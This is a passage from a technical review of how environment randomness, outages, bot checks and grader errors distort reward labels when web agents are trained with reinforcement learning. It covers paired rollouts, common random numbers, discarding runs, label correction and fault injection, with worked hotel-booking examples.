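An agent's steps can vary between runs even when the final result doesn't. The agent failed one question in a separate test set in all three runs. In one run it rounded a figure that it shouldn't have, and in another it divided by the wrong revenue. A reward of zero is correct for both runs, but the division was a good step in the run with the rounding error and a bad one in the other.

Random variation also misleads developers who keep any change that seems to help. Galeone and colleagues tested a program that changed the agent's settings and kept a change if a single run scored at least one point higher. The agent gained 14 points on the questions used for tuning but only 1.5 on new ones (95% confidence interval −5.3 to +7.2).

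### Testing two actions under the same conditions

Developers often only need to know which of two actions is better. Suppose the hotel page has a quick-booking form that runs on the same server as the reserve button. The form gets the room 60% of the time when the server is healthy and 10% of the time when it is faulty. The server is healthy 80% of the time, so the form's average success rate is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50$. The button's average is 0.66, so the true gap is 0.16.

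A developer who has eight rollouts for each action can arrange the environment draws in several ways:

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| One draw for the button and another for the form | 0.40 |
| A separate draw for each of the 16 rollouts | 0.24 |
| One draw shared by all 16 rollouts | 0.23 |
| Eight draws, each shared by one rollout of each action | 0.21 |

Testing each action in its own single draw is by far the worst arrangement. In 16% of cases, the button's rollouts all meet a faulty server and the form's all meet a healthy one, so the estimated gap centers on $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$. The variance of the estimate is

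$$0.078 + 0.040 + \frac{0.146 + 0.210}{8} \approx 0.163$$

where the first two terms are the environment variances of the button and the form, and the fraction is the agent's sampling.

When all 16 rollouts share one draw, both actions run against the same server. The expected gap is then 0.2 if the server is healthy and 0 if it is faulty, and this difference adds a variance of only 0.006. This 0.006 replaces the 0.078 and 0.040, so the total falls to 0.051.

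Sharing one draw therefore makes an absolute label less reliable but can help a comparison between actions. The standard deviation of the button's own label rises from 0.17 with separate draws to 0.31 with a shared one, while the standard deviation of the gap falls slightly. With 19 or more rollouts per action, separate draws estimate the gap better, because a single draw shows the gap under only one condition. Pairing the actions within each of many draws avoids this problem. Even so, every standard deviation in the table is larger than the gap of 0.16, so eight rollouts per action will often rank the two actions wrongly.

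Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of a difference between two outcomes, averaged over $m$ paired runs:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\text{Var}(Y_1) + \text{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)\Big)$$

Pairing reduces the variance when the same conditions tend to help or hurt both actions, because the covariance is then positive. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance? (2025)* tested pairing in an economic simulation and likewise found that it helps when the paired outcomes are positively correlated and makes no difference when they are uncorrelated. If a fault that hurts one action helps the other, the covariance is negative and pairing increases the variance.

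The request form from the earlier example gets the room 70% of the time whether or not the server works, so its covariance with the button is zero. Putting all 16 rollouts in one draw then gives a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.23 for either separate draws or eight paired draws. A developer who doesn't know which faults affect which actions is therefore safer with several shared draws than with one.

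Comparing runs with different random draws can also reward luck directly. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) copied the state of a survival game, let an unchanged agent play on from there seven times, and continued from the best result. This raised the total reward by 12.8%. But at 84.9% of these decisions, all seven continuations began with the same action, and most of the gain came from keeping lucky outcomes.

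That is a legitimate way to score more points in a game that allows it, but it would be a mistake for step labels. If a developer marked the first action of the best continuation as good and the first actions of the others as bad, the same action would usually get both labels.

### Giving each event its own random number

Two simulated runs can have different faults even if they start from the same random seed. A simulator normally takes random numbers in order from a single sequence. Suppose the fifth number determines whether the payment fails. If one agent makes an extra search before paying, and the simulator uses a number to decide whether that search fails, the payment gets the sixth number instead. Every later event shifts as well, so the faults can differ for the rest of the run.

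Buffalo and colleagues describe the problem in models of epidemics. In their example, a vaccine that does nothing at all still changes who falls ill later, because the program draws a number to check whether it worked. Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed $s$ and the identity of the event $e$:

$$U_e = g(s, \text{event}_e)$$

The payment then gets the same number in both runs, whatever the agent did before it. The vaccine example also suggests a simple way to test a simulated website, which is to add a harmless action to a run and check whether any later fault changes. If one does, the runs don't share their draws properly. An event that occurs in only one run, such as a payment the other agent never attempts, has no counterpart to match.

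Sakib adopted this method. An event's identity consists of the tool, the record it acts on and how many times that combination has occurred in the run, for example "second attempt to refund order 1043". The identity leaves out free text, so an agent can't avoid an outage by rewording its request. Two agents under the same draw can still meet different faults, because some faults, such as rate limits, depend on the calls each agent has already made.

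### Training on paired rollouts

Sakib mainly asked whether sharing a draw of conditions across rollouts helps an agent learn. The training method runs each task eight times and scores each rollout by its reward relative to the group, as GiGPO does for its whole-run score. Each rollout gets its own draw in the independent design, while all eight share one in the paired design and the next group gets a new one. Both designs expose an individual rollout to the same range of conditions.

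Pairing makes the reward comparisons more precise. The variance of the difference between two rewards is

$$\text{Var}(R_i - R_j) = \begin{cases} 2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}) & \text{independent} \\ 2\sigma^2_{\text{rest}} & \text{paired} \end{cases}$$

so pairing reduces it by exactly the luck share. With a luck share of 0.35, matching that precision without pairing would take $1/(1-0.35) \approx 1.5$ times as many comparisons.

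Training doesn't use these differences alone, however. The update to the model is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar R)\, S_i$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $\bar R$ is their average reward, and $S_i$ is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make rollout $i$ more likely. Pairing leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, although this no longer holds exactly if the method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as Sakib's training did. The variance of the update depends on how the rewards and directions combine, and pairing can increase it.

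Sakib gives a counterexample with a single choice between two actions. The agent picks each action half the time, only the first is correct, and the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer 10% of the time. Sharing the grader's errors across eight rollouts reduces the variance of the reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450, but more than doubles the variance of the update, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. When a shared error occurs, all eight rewards are zero, so the update is zero. Separate errors usually remove the reward from only one or two correct rollouts, so the update changes less.

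For grader errors of this kind, pairing reduces the variance of the update exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_c\|^2 < \frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\,\|S_i - \bar S\|^2$$

Here $g_c$ is the update without grader errors, $r_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ truly succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $\bar S$ is the average direction. The left side is the size of the update that a shared error would eliminate. The right side measures how far the successful rollouts' directions lie from the average, which determines how much noise separate errors add. In the counterexample, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014. For Sakib's language-model agent, the left side was about a fifth to a quarter of the right, so pairing helped.

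The benefit of shared errors is clearest when all eight rollouts are correct, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them. If the grader errs separately on each rollout at a rate of 10%, at least one rollout gets a wrong grade in 57% of such groups. When exactly one does, it scores −2.47 and the others score +0.35 each, purely because of the grader error. In training, such false differences appeared in 55.8% of the all-correct groups with separate errors and in none with shared errors.

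The learning results were less clear. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model three times with each design. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 24 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. Sakib registered the success criterion before most of the runs. Pairing had to raise validation success, averaged over training, by a mean of at least 0.03 and improve it in all three matched pairs of runs.

Under tool faults, the average improvement was 0.037, but the individual differences were +0.054, −0.002 and +0.059, so the result missed the criterion. Under grader errors, the average improvement was 0.003, which missed the criterion by much more. At the end of training, the paired agents succeeded on 66.8% of test tasks with tool faults and the independent ones on 61.8%. The paired agents did better in all three comparisons, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points.

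This is weak evidence of a benefit for learning. Each design had only three runs, and repeating one of the grader-error runs on different hardware changed its validation score by 0.05, more than the average difference between the designs under either type of noise. The evidence that pairing reduces variance is stronger. At eight checkpoints from two training runs, pairing reduced the variance of the update by 40% to 63% under tool faults and by 21% to 30% under grader errors. But one of those runs belonged to the pair that showed no improvement in the validation average, so less noise in the updates did not reliably lead to faster learning.

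Pairing can also waste rollouts. If a shared outage makes the task impossible, all eight fail, leaving no difference in reward to compare. Under tool faults, every rollout received the same reward in 52% to 54% of paired groups, compared with about 13% of independent groups. Sakib didn't determine how much useful information the lost comparisons would have contained.

Sakib compared whole runs. To apply the idea to steps, a developer would restore the state before a step, try each candidate action under the same draw, and repeat this over several draws. The variance formula for reward differences would still apply, but the experiment doesn't show how much the resulting step labels would improve an agent.

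### What repetition costs and where it is impossible

Repeated runs quickly become expensive. Measuring the luck share for 16 tasks takes 1,024 rollouts, and the result applies only to the current version of the agent. The seven runs of the finance agent on 18 questions cost about $222, excluding grading. At eight rollouts per label, estimating the roughly 40,000 labels in Web-Shepherd's training data would take about 323,000 rollouts.

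Detecting small improvements in an agent takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point gain on their benchmark takes about nine full runs for each agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36. *PersonaTrail* repeated its evaluation for only two of six models because the full set would have required millions of browser steps.

When the goal is an average over many tasks, adding tasks usually helps more than adding repetitions. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 runs, where success varies five times as much between tasks as between attempts. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. The same reasoning favors labeling many steps with a few rollouts each when the labels will train a reward model. It doesn't apply when a developer needs an accurate label for one particular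 step.

Pairing runs requires a simulator, a replay system or a grader whose randomness the developer can control. Nobody outside the company that runs a live hotel site can restore its servers to the moment before a click or make the same outage happen twice. Repeating the earlier clicks leads to a similar page, but the stock, prices and server load may have changed.

A developer can sometimes approximate pairing by trying both actions at nearly the same time and repeating the test on several days. The two runs then share the same long outages and the same version of the site, but not the same dropped connections or pop-ups. They can also interfere with each other, as parallel rollouts can.

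Keeping the agent fixed while the site varies can be just as hard as keeping the site fixed. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors (2026)* reports a test in which a commercial model received the same request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 replies were entirely correct. A developer using such a service can't replay the agent's choices by fixing a seed. Comparing averages over many runs still works, but a single pair of runs can't show whether the site or the agent caused a different result.

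## Discarding environment failures, correcting labels and training with faults

Developers who train agents on live websites can't freeze the sites or repeat their outages. The simplest way to handle runs spoiled by site changes or outages is to discard them. Developers can also correct the labels afterwards, stop labeling individual steps, or train the agent on deliberate faults so that real ones do less damage.

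### Recording why each run ended

*OpenWebRL* trains on live sites and tries to separate the sites' failures from the agent's. Each run has its own isolated browser, so a crash or leftover cookie in one run can't affect another. The software retries the first page load several times, because connection resets and temporary bot checks often clear up.

When a run ends, the software records the reason. The agent may have finished, run out of steps, written too long a response or repeatedly used the wrong format. Or a browser action may have failed, the browser's container may have crashed, or the site may never have loaded. Sites that repeatedly fail to load can go on a list of hosts excluded from later training.

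The software also compares the browser before and after each action and sends the agent a short message about the result. The message might report that a click had no visible effect, or that a field contains something other than what the agent typed. This reveals some of the hidden state to both the agent and the judge. In training with runs of up to 15 steps, removing these messages lowered success by 5 to 8 points on three live benchmarks.

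A site's failure can still affect the labels even if the software records why each run ended. By default, a run that ends in an environment error gets a reward of zero, the same as a run with a wrong answer. The software can exclude a run from training if the infrastructure failed or the judge timed out. But a page that loads normally and shows a CAPTCHA causes no technical error. The agent may then give up or run out of steps, so the recorded reason looks like an agent failure.

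OpenWebRL examines 100 failed runs on Online-Mind2Web, collected without the paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs in its main tests. Blocked or broken pages caused 51 of the failures, typically after the agent had followed a reasonable strategy. Poor reasoning or missing knowledge caused 27, misclicks and similar errors 13, and unclear tasks or judging mistakes 9. Labels based on the final reward would therefore give zero to many good steps in about half of these runs.

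It also matters whether an excluded run still counts in the average for its group. Suppose two of five runs succeed, one fails through the agent's mistake, and two fail because the browser crashed. If the crashed runs count as zeros, the average is 0.4 and the run with the agent's mistake scores −0.4. Without them, the average is 0.67 and that run scores −0.67. The second score is right if the crashes were unrelated to the agent's actions.

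OpenWebRL also discards any group of five runs whose rewards are all equal, partly to remove groups that environment failures dominate. These groups would not have changed the agent, and replacing them with more informative ones made training more stable. However, the filter misses failures that affect only some of the runs in a group. Suppose the agent does everything right on a site that blocks 30% of runs at random. All five runs succeed in 17% of groups and all five fail in 0.2%. The filter keeps the other 83%, where every difference in reward comes from the blocks.

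### How discarding runs biases labels

Discarding blocked runs gives a fair estimate of how an action would do without blocks, provided the action doesn't affect the chance of a block. On live sites, it often does. Let $b(a)$ be the chance that action $a$ triggers a bot check that ends the run, and $q(a)$ the chance of success otherwise. The action's real success rate is

$$Q(a) = \big(1-b(a)\big)\,q(a)$$

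but the average over the remaining runs is $q(a)$. Suppose an agent can look for a hotel with free cancellation either by opening twenty hotel pages at once or by using the site's filter:

| Action | Chance of a block | Success if not blocked | Real success rate | Label after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open twenty pages | 40% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Use the filter | 5% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

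The filter is the better choice, but the labels rate opening twenty pages higher. An agent trained on them will trigger more bot checks, and the developer will discard those runs too. Collecting more rollouts makes the labels more precise but doesn't correct the error. Automatic retries can have a similar effect. If the software repeats a rate-limited request until it works and doesn't tell the agent, the agent never learns that it was sending requests too fast.

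Looking for site errors only in failed runs also biases the labels. Suppose a pop-up appears in half of all runs. The agent succeeds 80% of the time without it and 40% of the time with it, or 60% overall. If the developer discards the failed runs with a pop-up and keeps the successful ones, the label is $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$, which is higher than the agent's 80% success rate without pop-ups. A developer who wants to exclude pop-ups has to discard every run that had one, including the successes.

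Failures that occur before the agent acts are safer to discard. If the browser never starts or the first page never loads, no action in that run could have caused the failure. OpenWebRL's list of unreachable hosts relies on errors of this kind. But a site may have refused the connection because of other runs from the same network, and the list also removes some of the most difficult sites from training.

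Counting the discarded runs helps detect the problem. In the hotel example, discard rates of 40% for the twenty pages and 5% for the filter would show that the choice of action affects blocking. If a developer discards a fraction $d$ of the runs and the rest succeed at rate $r$, the success rate without discarding must lie between $(1-d)r$ and $(1-d)r+d$, depending on how the discarded runs would have ended. This gives 0.54 to 0.94 for the twenty pages and 0.71 to 0.76 for the filter. The ranges overlap, so the developer can't tell from the remaining runs which action is better without knowing why the others failed.

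Some training methods discard every failed run, whatever the cause. Excluding aborted tasks, the success rate on live tasks fell below 30% when the OpenWebRL team trained an agent to imitate only its own successful runs, and rose above 50% when they used reinforcement learning. The two methods also selected their tasks differently, so discarding failures may not explain the whole gap.

### Correcting labels with a model

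*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps the runs and tries to correct their labels. It uses mathematics problems and starts from hard-rule labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds.

In the first stage, a language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step explicitly corrected the step in question. If so, that continuation counts as a failure for the step. In the second stage, a process reward model learns from the resulting labels and then scores every step itself. Where its score $r$ differs from the label $y$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label:

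$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A new model learns from the revised labels, and the process repeats.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the average F1 score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after both. This 27-point gain is the method's headline result. The gain was smaller when the reward model chose the best of eight solutions. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a majority vote among the eight answers, with no reward model, reached 75.8%.

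The method assumes that a step is right or wrong regardless of who continues from it, but a web agent's chance of success does depend on who continues. The first stage could therefore penalize good web actions. Suppose the agent presses the reserve button, the connection drops, and a second press works. A language model could easily mistake the second press for a correction of the first and mark the first as bad, although both were right.

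The second stage can distort probabilities. Suppose a press on the reserve button succeeds 66% of the time and each label comes from a single rollout, so 66% of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0. A model that can't tell these cases apart learns to predict 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the zeros are far enough from this prediction for the method to replace them with 0.66, while the ones stay. The average label becomes

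$$0.34 \times 0.66 + 0.66 \times 1 \approx 0.88$$

For an action that succeeds 40% of the time, the same rule replaces the ones and keeps the zeros, so the average falls to 0.16. Pushing labels toward 0 or 1 is useful when every step is either right or wrong, but on a site with random outcomes it exaggerates the difference between a fairly good action and a fairly poor one. Labels averaged over several rollouts would trigger fewer replacements because they usually lie closer to the prediction.

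Errors shared by many labels are harder to correct. If most of the data comes from one long outage, a model trained on it will reproduce the wrong labels and may overwrite the few correct ones from a normal day. Drift causes the same problem. After a redesign, new labels may correctly show that an old action no longer works, but a model trained mostly on the old site will predict that it does and replace those labels. A test in a simulator with known success rates and planted outages would show how serious these problems are.

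### Giving the whole run one score

Some developers avoid noisy step labels by not labeling individual steps. When Chen and colleagues trained agents for RiskWebWorld, their benchmark of merchant and product checks, they compared the total rewards of four runs of each task. They gave every step in a run the same score, which was the run's reward minus the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation. They chose this over step-level scores because rewards on live sites are sparse, and they argue that it overcomes the randomness of the environment. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 20.2% to 36.4% and that of a second model from 12.2% to 20.0%. They report no comparison with step-level scores, so these gains don't show that whole-run scores work better. OpenWebRL also gives every step in a run the same score.

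The main advantage is that whole-run scores don't require matching pages. A changed advert can't leave a step without a comparison, and two checkout pages with different hidden states can't end up in the same group. The reward still depends partly on luck. If a site blocks one of four otherwise perfect runs, the average reward is 0.75. Before division by the standard deviation, each step's score is −0.75 in the blocked run, even for steps before the block, and +0.25 in the other three.

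Chen and colleagues' reward may reduce this problem a little. A correct answer earns 1, but a run without one can still earn 0.3 if a judge model rates its steps as reasonable. A sensible run that the site blocked could therefore score above a careless one, if the judge distinguishes the two.

Whole-run scores also mix the quality of a step with everything that happened before it. Say an agent starts with a 60% chance of success, but the room it wants sells out, which lowers the chance to 20%. Going back to the list raises it to 40%. The correct advantage for going back is +0.20, but the average whole-run score for that step is $0.40-0.60 = -0.20$.

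This does less harm when the score trains the agent directly than when it trains a process reward model. Every action available on the sold-out page carries the same penalty of 0.40, so going back still scores higher than the alternatives, and training favors it on average. A process reward model trained on these scores would rate going back after a sell-out below mediocre steps in runs that were going well.

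Developers who use only whole-run scores miss the gains that Feng and colleagues got on WebShop by adding step labels. Those gains may be smaller on a live site because fewer pages match.

Whole-run scores also reward mistakes in successful runs. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) studies this in agents that solve problems by writing Python code. If an agent writes faulty code, gets an error, fixes the code and reaches the right answer, the faulty code earns the same reward as the fix. The paper's method replaces the failed attempt in the training data with the working code. If the two versions differ greatly, it also replaces the agent's original reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.7% to 72.7%.

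Python usually returns the same error for the same code, so a failed attempt is normally the agent's mistake. But a web request may fail because the connection dropped. Removing such failures from the training data and keeping only the retries would leave the agent with no examples of what to do when a site fails. Xu and colleagues saw a related risk with one of their models and left 30% of its runs unedited so that it could still learn to recover from errors.

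### Training with deliberate faults

Instead of removing faults from the data, a developer can add them to a simulator and let the agent learn to handle them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency where the agent plans trips by searching a local database for flights, hotels and restaurants. During training, each tool call could fail at random with a message that the tool was unavailable. Wu and colleagues varied the failure rate from 0% to 10%, then tested every agent without faults.

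Test success changed little at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, learning was slower and more erratic, and the final success rate was clearly lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that the faults prevented too many runs from succeeding, so the agent received too little reward to learn from. The example runs the agent first learned from averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, a 5% failure rate affects about 38% of runs and a 10% rate about 62%.

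The error message may have made the problem worse, because "not available" suggests a lasting outage. Each failure was random, so repeating the call would usually have worked, but an agent that believed the message would stop using a tool it needed.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that training with faults can help. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains agents to handle customer requests by calling tools. Some tool responses are errors, and others are incomplete, misleading or padded with irrelevant details. The simulated user may also be vague, change their mind or add unnecessary information, but their underlying goal stays the same, so this behavior doesn't make the task impossible.

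NoisyAgent runs each task 64 times and adds faults to at most half of these runs. Training starts without faults. When the success rate with faults comes within 5 percentage points of the rate without them, NoisyAgent makes the faults more severe and adds them to more runs.

NoisyAgent also compares faulty runs only with other faulty runs, and clean runs only with clean ones. Suppose three of four clean runs succeed and one of four faulty runs does. In a single group, the average would be 0.5, so every success would score +0.5 and every failure −0.5. With separate groups, a faulty run scores +0.75 if it succeeds and −0.25 if it fails. NoisyAgent then divides these scores by their group's standard deviation, which this example omits. Two faulty runs can still encounter different faults, so some luck remains. Using the same fault schedule for both, as Sakib did, would reduce it.

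NoisyAgent raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success by 1.3 to 5.5 points across six types of task with faults, compared with the same reinforcement-learning method trained without faults. On the clean versions of the tasks, the gains were 0.5 to 2.5 points. A 32-billion-parameter model also improved on all the tasks. The faulty tests use the same two broad categories of disturbance as the training, and several members of the NoisyAgent team helped make them, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar kinds of fault.

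Meituan, the Chinese delivery company whose researchers helped develop NoisyAgent, used a similar approach for a much larger model. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 simulated environments, with several types of fault that gradually become more severe. Meituan credits this training with making the model more robust, but the model's overall scores, such as 29.3% on the task set VitaBench, also reflect many other changes to its training. Because the two projects share researchers, LongCat does not independently confirm NoisyAgent's results.

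### Why the fault experiments seem to disagree

Wu and colleagues found that frequent faults hurt an agent even on clean tests, whereas NoisyAgent improved on clean tests. An experiment by the NoisyAgent team explains much of the difference. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Success with faults | Success without faults |
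|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No faults | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Faults in every run | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Faults in some runs, constant difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Faults in some runs, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

When every training run had faults, the agent did much worse on clean tasks than an agent trained without faults, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment at a 10% failure rate. It did worse even on tasks with faults. Keeping some runs clean made far more difference than gradually raising the difficulty, which added only 1.5 points on tasks with faults and 0.75 on tasks without. The experiment doesn't show whether the clean runs or the separate comparisons helped, because the version with faults in every run had neither.

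In Wu and colleagues' setup, any run could have faults from the start of training, and all eight runs of a task shared one average, so a run could score below the others only because more of its tool calls had failed. Their model was also smaller, and a travel plan counted as a full success only if it met every requirement, so successful runs may have been too rare for the agent to learn from.

The type of fault may matter too. A truncated or misleading response gives the agent a reason to check its information, which is also useful on tasks without faults. The agent learns little from a random "not available" message except to try again.

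Finally, Wu and colleagues tested their agents only without faults, so their results show how much training with faults hurt performance in those conditions, but not whether it helped agents recover from errors when faults occur. Repeating their experiment with faults in only half of the runs, separate averages, and tests both with and without faults would show how much of the disagreement remains.

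### Which faults a label should include

Whether a fault belongs in a label depends on what the label is for. A label meant to guide an agent on the live web should include the faults that occur there, at the rate they occur.

In the earlier example, the reserve button succeeds 80% of the time with a healthy server and 10% with a faulty one, while the request form succeeds 70% of the time with either. If the server is faulty in a fraction $f$ of runs, the button's value is $0.8-0.7f$, so the button is the better choice only when $f$ is below one in seven. Training with faults in a quarter of the runs would therefore teach the agent to use the form, even though the button is better on a site that fails only 5% of the time.

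A label for skill has a different purpose, such as comparing two agents that ran on different days. It should exclude faults that the agent neither caused nor could have anticipated, since one agent may have met more of them. But if the agent triggered a bot check by opening twenty pages at once, the resulting block reflects its skill and should count. The label should also reflect how the agent responds to faults it didn't cause. For example, after a time-out on the payment page, checking whether the booking went through is better than paying again immediately. A developer who discards the whole run loses the evidence of which the agent did.

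A developer can keep both options by storing separate results for a healthy and a faulty server. If the server's failure rate then falls from 20% to 5%, the developer can update the live label for the reserve button from 0.66 to 0.765 without any new rollouts. This works only for faults that the developer can detect. If a search tool silently leaves out half the hotels, the omission affects both sets of results.
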